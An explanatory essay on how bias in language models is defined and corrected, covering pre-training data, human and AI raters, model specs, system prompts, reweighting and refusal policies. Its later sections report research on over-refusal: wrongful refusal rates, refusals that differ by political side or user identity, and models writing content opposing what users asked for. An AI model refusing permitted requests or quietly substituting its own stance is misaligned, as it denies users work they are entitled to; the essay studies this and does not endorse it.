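# Who should decide how bias in a language model is corrected

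## How a language model's answers are shaped and corrected

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. People consult them about politics as well as recipes and code. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. Many users and researchers find the answers biased, and developers do correct them. But any correction needs a target, and people disagree about what it should be and who should decide it.

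A user might ask a chatbot whether her city should shift part of its police funding to social services. Some of what she needs is factual, such as what the police department costs and what happened in cities that tried something similar. The rest depends on what a city owes its residents, which people dispute and which has no established correct answer. The chatbot's response depends on choices that several groups of people made before she asked.

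### Bulk text

In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most companies keep this text private, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data for each stage of its models' training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes those stages, starting with pre-training on 5.9 trillion tokens, much of the text from the web. The institute's team decided what went into this text by removing duplicates, setting the proportions of different sources, and repeating documents it rated higher in quality. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering.

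The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given the question about police funding, it may continue with an opinion column, an angry forum reply or more questions, because such text follows similar questions in its training data.

The model already has political leanings at this point. Ceron and colleagues sampled about 474,000 documents from the Olmo 3 pre-training collection and used two language models to classify them. About 3.8% were classified as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning, with the rest neutral or not political. In tests, the classifiers missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones, so the true gap may be wider. The researchers then gave Olmo 3 and two other models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in many rewordings, and compared the models' positions on eight policy issues with those in the training documents.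 The positions matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is a perfect match), and most of the models showed this pattern before any further training. A correlation over eight issues cannot establish that the documents caused the models' positions, but they probably contributed.

A curator could correct the model at this stage by dropping some documents and adding or repeating others. But Ceron and colleagues found very similar positions across pre-training collections with little or no overlap, so ordinary differences in curation seem to matter little, and a curator would have to deliberately target political content. This kind of correction is also slow. The base-model stages took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their larger model, and developers are unlikely to repeat them just to change how a chatbot talks about the police.

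### Example answers and ratings

Developers do much of their deliberate shaping of a model's answers in post-training, the stage after the model has learned from bulk text in pre-training. Post-training uses far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under 1% of the pre-training amount.

The developer first fine-tunes the model on example answers, collecting prompts with good replies and training the model to produce replies like them. Olmo 3 had 2.1 million such examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe. Some 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and large blocks were mathematics exercises. Very few of the examples touch on politics, but those that do lean further left than the web text. Ceron and colleagues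 classed 2.3% of the examples they sampled as left-leaning and under 0.4% as right-leaning, a ratio of about six to one, compared with less than two to one in the web text. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides, perhaps without meaning to, what a normal answer to a political question looks like. The developer can correct bias at this stage by adding examples that handle such questions in the preferred way or removing ones that don't.

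It is easier to judge an answer than to write one, so developers next have the model produce two or more replies to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, gives a plain account of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The comparisons typically go to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any reply a score $r$. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

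$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training sets the scores so that these chances fit the choices the raters made. The chatbot then practises against the reward model, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer an answer in favour of shifting the police money and three prefer an answer against. The reward model will score the answer in favour about 0.85 higher. Training that pushes hard for high scores will then yield that answer nearly every time, and the view of the other three raters all but vanishes. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs. Olmo 3 used about 150,000 of them.)

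It matters who the raters are. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He could mostly find out how raters compare answers, but he found little about how companies select and train the raters or about their backgrounds. He often couldn't tell who had chosen the objectives either.

AI models increasingly replace human raters, judging or generating replies according to a written description of a good reply. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The company also uses AI graders to test its finished models. Two models from different companies agreed on 92% of their verdicts about even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar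 exercise. This is good evidence that the AI graders apply the same instructions in the same way, but it doesn't show that the instructions are right. A developer using human raters can correct the model by recruiting different people, whereas with AI raters, whoever writes the description has most of the power.

### Written rules

The examples, ratings and traits reflect some idea of how the model should behave, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written theirs down. OpenAI's Model Spec (short for specification) dates from 2024, and the company updated it on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The earliest version included the default "Assume an objective point of view", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

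OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target that staff train models toward and test them against, usually zero to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people to read, whereas Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for Claude and use it in training. The Spec contains detailed guidelines with sample compliant and non-compliant replies, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes. Askell and colleagues prefer to explain their reasons and rely on the model's judgment, keeping absolute prohibitions for a handful of cases such as weapons of mass destruction.

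OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish rules that no one outside the company can switch off from defaults that users or businesses can change. OpenAI ranks instructions, from highest authority to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a user can get a one-sided case by explicitly asking for it, but the model should not give one just because of the user's tone. On political subjects, Claude by default gives balanced information and does not volunteer opinions. A business that builds on Claude may turn off the balanced perspectives, and Askell and colleagues give the example of a service for debate practice.

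Employees write these documents. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change, and dozens have contributed text. The company also takes feedback from the public, and a group from across its departments approves the final version. Anthropic names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, thanks outside reviewers, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. It is less clear who may amend Anthropic's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not address who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

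Correcting bias at this level means amending the Spec, and an amendment affects the model's behavior only to the extent that the model is successfully trained to follow it. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because, in new situations, a model may behave in ways its trainers did not intend.

### System prompts and filters

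The system prompt is a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The deployer writes it, and may be the model's developer, on its own website, or any business that builds a product on the model. The deployer can change the prompt without altering the model's parameters, which makes it the quickest place to intervene. In 2025 Anthropic added a list of even-handed behaviours to the system prompt of its Claude.ai website, and found that such prompts can make a substantial difference, though not a reliable one. Customers who reach Claude through its programming interface need not follow that list and may set the model up to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of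 the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and that more users trusted them.

The last layers are outside the model. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers, programs that look for signs of forbidden uses such as deceptive campaigns or voter fraud, and a banner that sends people with questions about voting to an outside source. Other filters block or rewrite a reply after the model has produced it. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for reducing bias, calls this post-processing. Policy and enforcement staff make the choices here, and they can change what a user sees without changing the model.

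### What the user sees

The user who asked about police funding may get an answer that argues for one side, for example that cities should move the money because armed officers are the wrong people to send to a mental-health crisis. Post-training could have caused this if the example answers or the raters leaned that way. A deployer could also have caused it through the system prompt. A campaign group might have instructed the model to make this case, and a police union could instruct the same model to make the opposite one.

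The model may instead give her the arguments on both sides without a verdict, with crisis teams and prevention on one side and response times and the fear of rising crime on the other. OpenAI and Anthropic aim for something like this in their models' default behavior, and a system prompt can reinforce it.

Or the assistant may tell her that it does not discuss politics. The model may have learned in training to refuse such requests, a filter may have caught the topic, or she may be talking to a bank's customer-service bot that the bank wants to keep to banking. When Anthropic put politically contentious requests to six models in 2025, refusal rates ranged from near zero for xAI's Grok 4 to 9% for Meta's Llama 4.

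The user's screen may not show which setting produced the answer, so a critic who wants it changed may not know whether to write to the developer or to the business that runs the site.

### What people mean by bias

A user who complains that an answer is biased may mean that it is factually wrong. For example, it might say that a city halved its police budget when the city cut it by a few percent. Cases like this are easy because the answer can be checked against a record.

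"Bias" can also mean that a model treats social groups unequally. Gallegos and colleagues use the word for disparate treatment or outcomes between groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. Some of the harms they list concern how a model portrays people, as when an answer about policing associates a minority with crime. Others concern how resources and opportunities are distributed, as when a company screens résumés with a model and reproduces old inequities in hiring.

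A user who calls an answer biased may mean that it leans politically. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five behaviours that count as political bias: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, amplifying the user's charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. An answer can show several of these even when every fact in it is correct.

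Fixing one of these problems may leave the others in place, since a balanced answer can still rest on an invented statistic. The fixes can also conflict. Gallegos and colleagues cite the reply "All lives matter" to "Black lives matter" as an example of erasure, a harm to a social group. A conservative user may well think a model leans left if it treats this reply as harmful. Ceron and colleagues call models' political positions "stances" rather than "bias", because people often take bias to be something that needs correcting.

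Suppose a developer finds that its model leans left on police funding. The developer has many ways to change the model's answer. It could move the answer toward what most of the public thinks, a position midway between the parties, wording that supporters and opponents of the police would both accept, or whatever the evidence best supports. There is no reason to expect these to be the same. Which one should the answer move toward, and who should have the authority to decide: the company, a government, the user, experts, or the public?

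## Bias as departure from a standard, and why correcting it takes a value judgment

"Bias" has a neutral sense, deviation from a standard, which is older than its usual use as an accusation. Danks and London (2017) start from this sense in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*. An estimate has a statistical bias if it deviates from the true value in the population. A judgment has a moral bias if it deviates from a moral norm, and a decision has a legal bias if, for example, it uses information that the law forbids using. The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. When Danks and London wrote, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the whole population. Calling either one morally biased also requires a view about how jobs ought to be distributed and some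 knowledge of why so few women (or men) hold them.

In his book *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly takes bias to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A basketball referee who keeps favouring the home team departs systematically from impartiality, while one who gets calls wrong at random is merely incompetent. A single answer from a chatbot is therefore rarely enough to show that it is biased. One has to ask it the same sort of question many times and look for a pattern.

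Suppose a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" nine times in ten, and nine in ten nurses in the user's country are women. Whether the model is biased depends on the standard. It is unbiased if its sentences should match the workforce. It is biased if it should treat men and women alike when nothing in the text indicates anyone's sex, in which case it should write "he" as often as "she". If it should say nothing about a person without evidence about that person, both pronouns are wrong and it should write "they".

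### The argument

Debiasing is any deliberate change to a model or its outputs meant to reduce departure from a chosen standard. The argument that it often takes a value judgment is short:

1. To call an output biased, and so in need of correction, is to presuppose a standard.
2. For many outputs several standards are available, and they conflict.
3. Facts alone do not settle which of them to use.
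4. So debiasing those outputs takes a value judgment, that is, a judgment about what is good, fair or important that the facts alone do not settle.

Philosophers dispute the definition behind the opening premise, that bias is a systematic departure from a standard, but their objections do little to weaken the argument. A critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two counterexamples. Someone who always makes the same mistake in long division departs systematically from the rules of arithmetic, and so does a referee from the rules of the game if he misunderstands one and misapplies it equally to both teams, but nobody would call either of them biased. Kelly replies that he is sharpening the concept for theoretical use, which may mean departing from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The counterexamples show only that some systematic departures are not biases,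 while the argument requires only that every bias is a departure from some standard.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson raises a more serious challenge in *Are Algorithms Value-Free*, which accepts a neutral use of "bias" for the assumptions that carry a reasoner from limited evidence to a conclusion that goes beyond it. Every reasoner needs such assumptions, so on this view bias need not depart from any norm. Kelly answers in *In Defense of Bias* that many central cases of bias don't involve this gap between evidence and conclusion. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, worry that accounts of this kind make good science biased. A chemist who melts one sample of bismuth at 271 degrees and concludes that all bismuth melts there is relying on such an assumption. Even if Johnson is right about the word, nobody wants to correct the chemist, so we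 still need a norm to pick out the biases that do need correcting, which is all the premise requires.

Researchers have often left the norm unstated. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology, all they could find from before May 2020. About 16% of the papers gave a vague reason for studying bias, or none. About 32% had no apparent ethical concern, and many of these focused on the system's performance instead. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of resources such as jobs or credit, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. "Racial bias" could mean that a system associated African-American names with unpleasant words, or that it rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first concerns how text portrays a group and the second how a system treats writers from that group,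 and fixing one may do nothing about the other.

The survey predates ChatGPT, and only 17 of the papers it reviewed dealt with language modelling or dialogue, so it now describes an earlier period of the field. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to say which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. OpenAI has at least answered the first question by listing five politically biased behaviours.

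### Standards that conflict

A hiring example shows how standards can conflict. Suppose a company uses a model to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would do the job well, and in group B, 30 would. The model picks 60 people from A, of whom 48 are suitable, and 30 from B, of whom 24 are suitable. In both groups, it picks 80% of the suitable applicants, and 80% of the people it picks are suitable. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally. But it also picks 12 of the 40 unsuitable applicants in A (30%) and only 6 of the 70 in B (about 9%), so an unsuitable applicant from A is more than three times as likely to be picked as one from B.

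The company could raise B's figure to 30% by passing 21 unsuitable applicants instead of 6. Then only 53% of those picked from B would be suitable, and managers might come to distrust anyone hired from B. It could instead pick equal numbers from each group, but that would upset the other measures again. A screen that never made a mistake would avoid most of these problems, though it would still pick twice as many people from A. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that several such measures cannot all hold in realistic conditions, even approximately. The philosopher Ricky Mouser, writing on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), complains that researchers often take whichever measure is already popular. In doing so, they settle moral trade-offs before anyone has discussed them.

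Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that a general-purpose model cannot be fair in all its uses by even one demanding measure. Applying a fairness measure requires specifying a population, a use and the attributes that shouldn't matter. A lender can specify all of these, but a chatbot's developer can't, because the same model will also edit emails and answer medical questions. A developer might want to remove gender information so that it can't influence loan decisions, but a user writing an email about a dispute at work may need the model to understand the gender dynamics, and a doctor needs it to know who is pregnant.

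Hiding sensitive attributes from the model doesn't work either. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found her South American trip easy because she grew up in Portugal. If "a country" replaces "Portugal", the reader loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil and could speak the language.

Anthis and colleagues make a weaker claim than the word "impossibility" suggests. They offer no mathematical derivation, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy these measures. They also suggest that models might eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in each context. Models have become much better at following instructions since 2024, but somebody would still have to say what fairness is in each context. For example, the paper mentions an open question about whether image searches for "CEO" should show men and women equally or in the proportions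 found among chief executives where the user lives, and a more capable model could do either.

### Why accuracy doesn't make the choice for us

Accuracy is one of several possible standards for a language model, so choosing it is itself a value judgment. Nine in ten nurses are women, but that fact doesn't determine whether a model should reproduce the proportion in sentences that mention one unnamed nurse. Even someone who has settled on accuracy has to make value judgments in pursuing it. Philosophers of science call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the chance of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

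The classic version of this argument is Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that scientists accept or reject hypotheses even though evidence never completely verifies one, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. This decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

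A little decision theory makes the point exact. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $a$ the harm of accepting it if it is false, and $b$ the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting does less harm on average when

$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability of safety above 50% is enough. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the scientist should require 99.9%. Experiments provide evidence about $p$, but weighing $a$ against $b$ means deciding how much a death matters compared with a wasted batch.

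The philosopher Heather Douglas found such value judgments in laboratory work. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) describes her example, in which toxicologists testing dioxin on animals have to choose a level of statistical significance. A lenient level produces more false alarms about cancer, and so more needless costs for industry, while a strict one misses more real cancers and endangers the public. With a fixed amount of data, toxicologists can't reduce both errors at once.

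Johnson applies the argument to machine learning. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg retells her example of a program that recognises human shapes. An engineer might tolerate a fair number of errors if the program switches on an office light, but very few if it controls when a self-driving car brakes.

The same reasoning applies to the nurse. If the model writes "she", it will be wrong one time in ten. If it writes "they", it will never be wrong, but it will be vaguer, and some readers will find it awkward. "She" is the better choice only if a wrong pronoun is less than ten times as bad as a vague one, and we can't determine that from employment statistics.

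The oldest objection is that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner replies that reporting a probability of $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. This reply is neat but not very satisfying, since a rough estimate may be good enough for nearly any purpose. A chatbot is less able to avoid such decisions. It can tell a user that about nine in ten nurses are women, but when it writes a story about a nurse it has to choose a pronoun, and a user who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs an answer she can act on.

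Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the argument's premise that scientists adopt a hypothesis because one result crossed a threshold. They argue that scientists use the threshold to help decide whether a result counts as evidence at all, and accept a theory on the basis of many different tests. Letting social values into these decisions, they say, would make disagreements harder to resolve, because people disagree about the values too. They may well be right about science. But they distinguish scientific judgments from practical decisions about what to do, and a chatbot that advises a patient is closer to the practical side. Sterkenburg, who takes a middle position on machine learning, thinks some of Johnson's reasoning moves too fast from gaps in the evidence to social values, since engineers often have good, purely truth-seeking reasons for their designs. He still concludes that putting those designs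 into practice inevitably brings in other values.

### Which outputs the argument covers

The argument has little force when a biased output is plainly false. Rudolph and colleagues imagine someone claiming that 80% of Americans can't reliably score above 450 on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admissions test, when the true figure is 30%. Correcting a model that kept repeating this claim would take the right number, which anyone could check. People who ask factual questions have already chosen truth over falsehood, even if that preference is itself a value judgment. Rudolph and colleagues also report that ChatGPT, given a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, tended to take "she" to mean the nurse even where the context ruled that out. This is a reading comprehension error, and it would be wrong under all three standards for the nurse sentence.

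A model can go wrong by relying on a true generalisation. Suppose older people in the United States are generally bad with computers, and a model predicts that Jan, who is elderly and has just arrived from Europe, will need help joining a video call. Older Europeans may be excellent with computers, so the generalisation is fragile, and more facts would fix the mistake. Now suppose the model advises a coach to leave Jan off a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men. This generalisation is true and holds up well across circumstances, yet Rudolph and colleagues regard the decision as a clear case of gender bias. The mistake is judging Jan by her sex instead of by how she plays, and calling that a mistake is a moral judgment.

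Another objection is that nearly everyone shares some moral standards. An early OpenAI model, GPT-2, completed "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Hardly anyone would defend these completions, so a developer can correct them without having to debate whose values to use. The correction still rests on a value judgment, but some value judgments are easy to make.

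But the people who set a standard may overestimate how widely others share it. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, recount that the makers of Kodak film once matched skin tones to a picture of a white model, so only light-skinned people looked right in photos. Presumably the photos looked fine to the film's makers. People also tend to agree less as the cases get more specific. Most would say that a model shouldn't stereotype women, but many of them would disagree about the nurse.

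People can give better and worse reasons for a value judgment, and those reasons can include facts, so the choice of standard isn't arbitrary or just a matter of taste. Danks and London discuss self-driving cars that must distribute risk between passengers and pedestrians. Some people think a car should treat all lives equally, and by their standard a car that favours its passengers is biased. Others think that favouring passengers is appropriate. If people would only trust cars that favour passengers, and these cars would greatly reduce road deaths, that would be a strong reason to allow them, even for someone who had supported equal treatment. It wouldn't prove that they should be allowed, since one could still hold that no company may trade a pedestrian's safety for its customers' trust. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make,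 and it seems reasonable to demand the same of developers.

Kelly, too, believes that some norms are objective. But he also holds that our views about who is biased on a topic depend on our views about the topic itself. If he is right, someone who thinks cities should fund the police more will tend to see bias in different answers from someone who thinks they should fund them less, and each may be reasoning sensibly from where they start. So a correct standard may exist without people being able to agree on what it is. (Whether anyone has the right to impose it is a separate matter.)

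The argument therefore applies to many outputs, but not all. In an answer about police funding, it applies to how confidently the model should speak where the evidence is mixed, and to how much space it should give to slower response times versus better care for people in a mental-health crisis. It doesn't apply to the size of the budget, or to what happened to crime in a city that cut its police budget, where the evidence is clear.

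### Leaving the model alone

Leaving a model uncorrected may sometimes be the best policy, but that choice also reflects somebody's values and needs a defence. No model is untouched, since people chose the training text, the example answers and the raters. An uncorrected model may also misrepresent the world. Rudolph and colleagues describe a set of images in which cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images raised the disparity to 68%. Similarly, if nine in ten nurses were women, a chatbot that always chose the likeliest next word would describe every nurse as a woman. Even if a model copied its data exactly, its developers would have decided that the existing pattern was good enough to pass on.

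Deery and Bailey, however, make a real case for restraint in the form of a dilemma. They distinguish getting things descriptively right, as a photograph does when it shows what was in front of the camera, from getting them normatively right, as a person does by acting well. They imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything morally objectionable. If it photographed a robbery, it would blur the robber, and the police would have no picture of his face. By imposing a moral standard on the image, the camera would destroy information that people need for moral purposes.

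Language models can present the same problem. Word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a point in space, put "woman" close to "homemaker" and far from "computer programmer". These positions are a bad guide to what the words mean, but they record fairly well how people have used them, and researchers have used embeddings to trace how American stereotypes changed over the twentieth century. Developers lose that record if they remove the association, but if they keep it, a program that ranks job applicants may use it and help keep women out of programming. The US government's complaint that debiasing suppresses the truth is about losing the record. Some critics deny that the record is accurate, because the people with the least power write little of the text that models learn from. Deery and Bailey accept that these critics may be right, but argue that developers would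 face the dilemma even with a fully accurate model.

They recommend mostly leaving the bias in the model and controlling its effects on the outputs. Orchestras did something similar when they had musicians audition behind a screen, which kept the panel's prejudices from affecting who got the job without removing them. There is also a practical reason to prefer this approach. Anthis and colleagues cite work showing that attempts to remove gender from word embeddings mostly hid it, since words with similar gender associations stayed close together.

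Controlling outputs makes the dilemma less severe, because the information stays available for the uses that need it. But a chatbot's developer has to decide case by case what to screen off, whereas an orchestra's screen always serves the same purpose. A historian might ask a model to describe a typical nurse of the 1950s to learn what people assumed at the time, and a recruiter might ask the same question to find a charming picture for an advertisement. The historian needs the stereotype and the recruiter may be better off without it, so the developer needs a standard for each and a way to tell them apart.

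## What reweighting, refusing and balancing each decide

A developer that has settled on a standard still has to move the model toward it. It can reweight the ratings or texts the model learns from, have the model refuse some requests, or have it balance the viewpoints within an answer. All three methods require engineering, but they also require inputs that no engineer can work out from the data.

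### Reweighting

Developers can reweight when the people who rate a model's answers don't resemble the people whose views are supposed to count. They sort the raters into groups, work out what share of the ratings each group gave, decide what share it should have had, and multiply each rating by

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{desired share}}{\text{observed share}}.$$

Suppose group A gives 80% of the ratings and group B gives 20%. For one answer about police funding, 70% of A's raters approve and 20% of B's do. Overall approval is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. The developer keeps any answer with at least 50% approval, so it keeps this one.

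Half of the country's residents are in group A and half are in group B, while the product's users are 65% A and 35% B. The developer could weight the ratings to match either population.

| Target | Weight on A | Weight on B | Approval | Passes at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters as they are (80:20) | 1 | 1 | 60% | Yes |
| Residents (50:50) | 0.625 | 2.5 | 45% | No |
| Users (65:35) | 0.8125 | 1.75 | 52.5% | Yes |

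People's opinions are the same in all of these rows. The answer passes if A's target share is at least 60% and fails otherwise, so the choice of population decides whether it passes. One argument for weighting to users is that they will read the answer. An argument against is that people who never use the chatbot still live under the laws that its users vote for. Also, if B's members stay away because they dislike the answers, weighting to users will keep the answers as they are. A developer that measures the distance between the model's opinion distribution and the public's also has to choose a population.

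The weights don't have to follow population shares. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which models how populations answer survey questions, gives three rules: weight groups by their share of the population, weight them equally, or give more weight to smaller groups. For the product's users, the last rule would swap the weights to 35% for A and 65% for B, lowering approval to 37.5%. That rule protects a minority that would otherwise lose every time, but it gives each minority member much more say than each majority member.

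Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) made many such choices in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. From the 1,394 raters in a public dataset, they drew a panel of 145 people resembling US adults, using a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each share to miss its target by a tenth. They set no quota for political affiliation, so a panel could meet every quota and still lean heavily toward one party. Each quota also covered only one attribute, so a panel with the right numbers of women and pensioners might still have far too few female pensioners. Only 56 of the 145 panellists in the training data were in the United States, because the researchers drew on raters from everywhere to keep the pool large enough.

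The panel still seems to have helped. Sana and colleagues trained one model on the panel's ratings and another on everybody's, then used GPT-5.2 to judge the models' answers against principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. It chose the panel's model 62% of the time. When they kept all the raters and weighted each by the chance of being drawn for the panel, the figure was only 52%. These results come from a single draw of the panel and an AI judge, so I would not rely on them heavily as evidence that the panel represents Americans. Sana and colleagues also call quotas imperfect proxies for values.

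Reweighting also can't create views that the raters didn't express. If B's few raters are unusual members of B, a weight of 2.5 magnifies whatever is unusual about them. Reweighting also adds noise, so 100 ratings weighted to match residents in the example above are about as precise as 64 unweighted ones. And a weighted approval of 52.5% still doesn't show that four-fifths of B's raters rejected the answer. A developer that minds this needs a way of combining the groups other than reweighting.

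### Refusing

A refusal policy determines which requests a model declines to answer. To apply it, the model or a separate filter has to estimate how likely a request is to violate the policy. Suppose the policy forbids deceptive campaign material, and a user asks for fifty short posts against the mayor's police budget, each in a different voice. The user may plan to pass them off as the work of fifty residents, or may be a teacher preparing a class on propaganda.

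The inductive risk calculation applies here too. The two possible mistakes are answering a request the model should refuse and refusing one it should answer. If the first is nine times as bad as the second, the model should refuse once the probability that a request is forbidden passes 10%. A developer that sets the threshold there is willing to turn away about nine teachers to stop one fake campaign. Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad one mistake is compared with the other, even if the developer never thought of it that way.

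Within a single model, it is hard to reduce wrongful refusals without increasing missed ones, or the reverse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the internal signals that make a model refuse raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and that at high strengths the gap between the two closed. Two older OpenAI models show how differently one company can balance the two errors. When *RefusalBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should sometimes have declined, GPT-4o wrongly refused 63% of the time and missed 4% of the refusals it should have made. For o4-mini, the figures were 18% and 22%.

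But some models make fewer of both errors than others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found almost no correlation between the two errors. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. The figures were 0.8% and 0.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 41% and 12% for Airavata, a model built for India. A developer therefore can't defend every wrongful refusal as necessary for safety, since some happen because the model is poor at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Improving this makes the threshold matter less often, but the model still can't tell the teacher from the campaigner if they type exactly the same words.

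A policy can also treat two sides unequally without mentioning either. If a model must refuse requests with an estimated risk above 10%, and it estimates 8% for a request from the left and 12% for the equivalent request from the right, it will answer the first and refuse the second, even though the estimates differ only slightly. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-5.5 in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a few narrower criticisms. When they asked it to attack Christianity, it wrote a critique under ten headings.

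*Poli-Bias* (2026) measured this kind of asymmetry with paired requests about international conflicts. The share of pairs in which a model fully refused only one side ranged from 0% to 18% across seven models. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about places that tolerate such criticism, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about places that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. Some models refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote one about Donald Trump.

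The Board couldn't tell what caused the difference, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. It sent its requests from Australia, where a flyer about the Thai king can't put its author in prison, as it can in Thailand. A developer would therefore have trouble defending these refusals as a way to protect users.

Models also treat users differently according to their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of the user along with political questions. Two Llama models' refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology and race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age and education. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between six systems and scripted users who differed only in the views they revealed. On abortion, Mistral's model refused conservatives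 more often, as did GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model to a smaller extent. Claude Opus 4.8 did the opposite, taking a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone.

Equal refusal rates may not be the right correction. If a model overestimates the risk from one side because of something in its training text, the developer should fix the estimates. But if one side's requests really are more often deceptive, as could happen in a particular election, using the same threshold for both sides will lead to more refusals for that side. Making the rates equal would then require a different threshold for each side. The company screening job applicants from two groups had the same problem.

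Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda includes answers that lay out both sides without choosing one, and by that definition Claude refused 92% of the time on abortion. Anthropic would regard many of those answers as what Claude should do. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that studies how companies and governments restrict expression, finds that outright refusals have become rare, but that models sometimes argue against the request instead. It also reports that when Princeton researchers asked for social media posts opposing a view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time, and a count of refusals would not include those posts.

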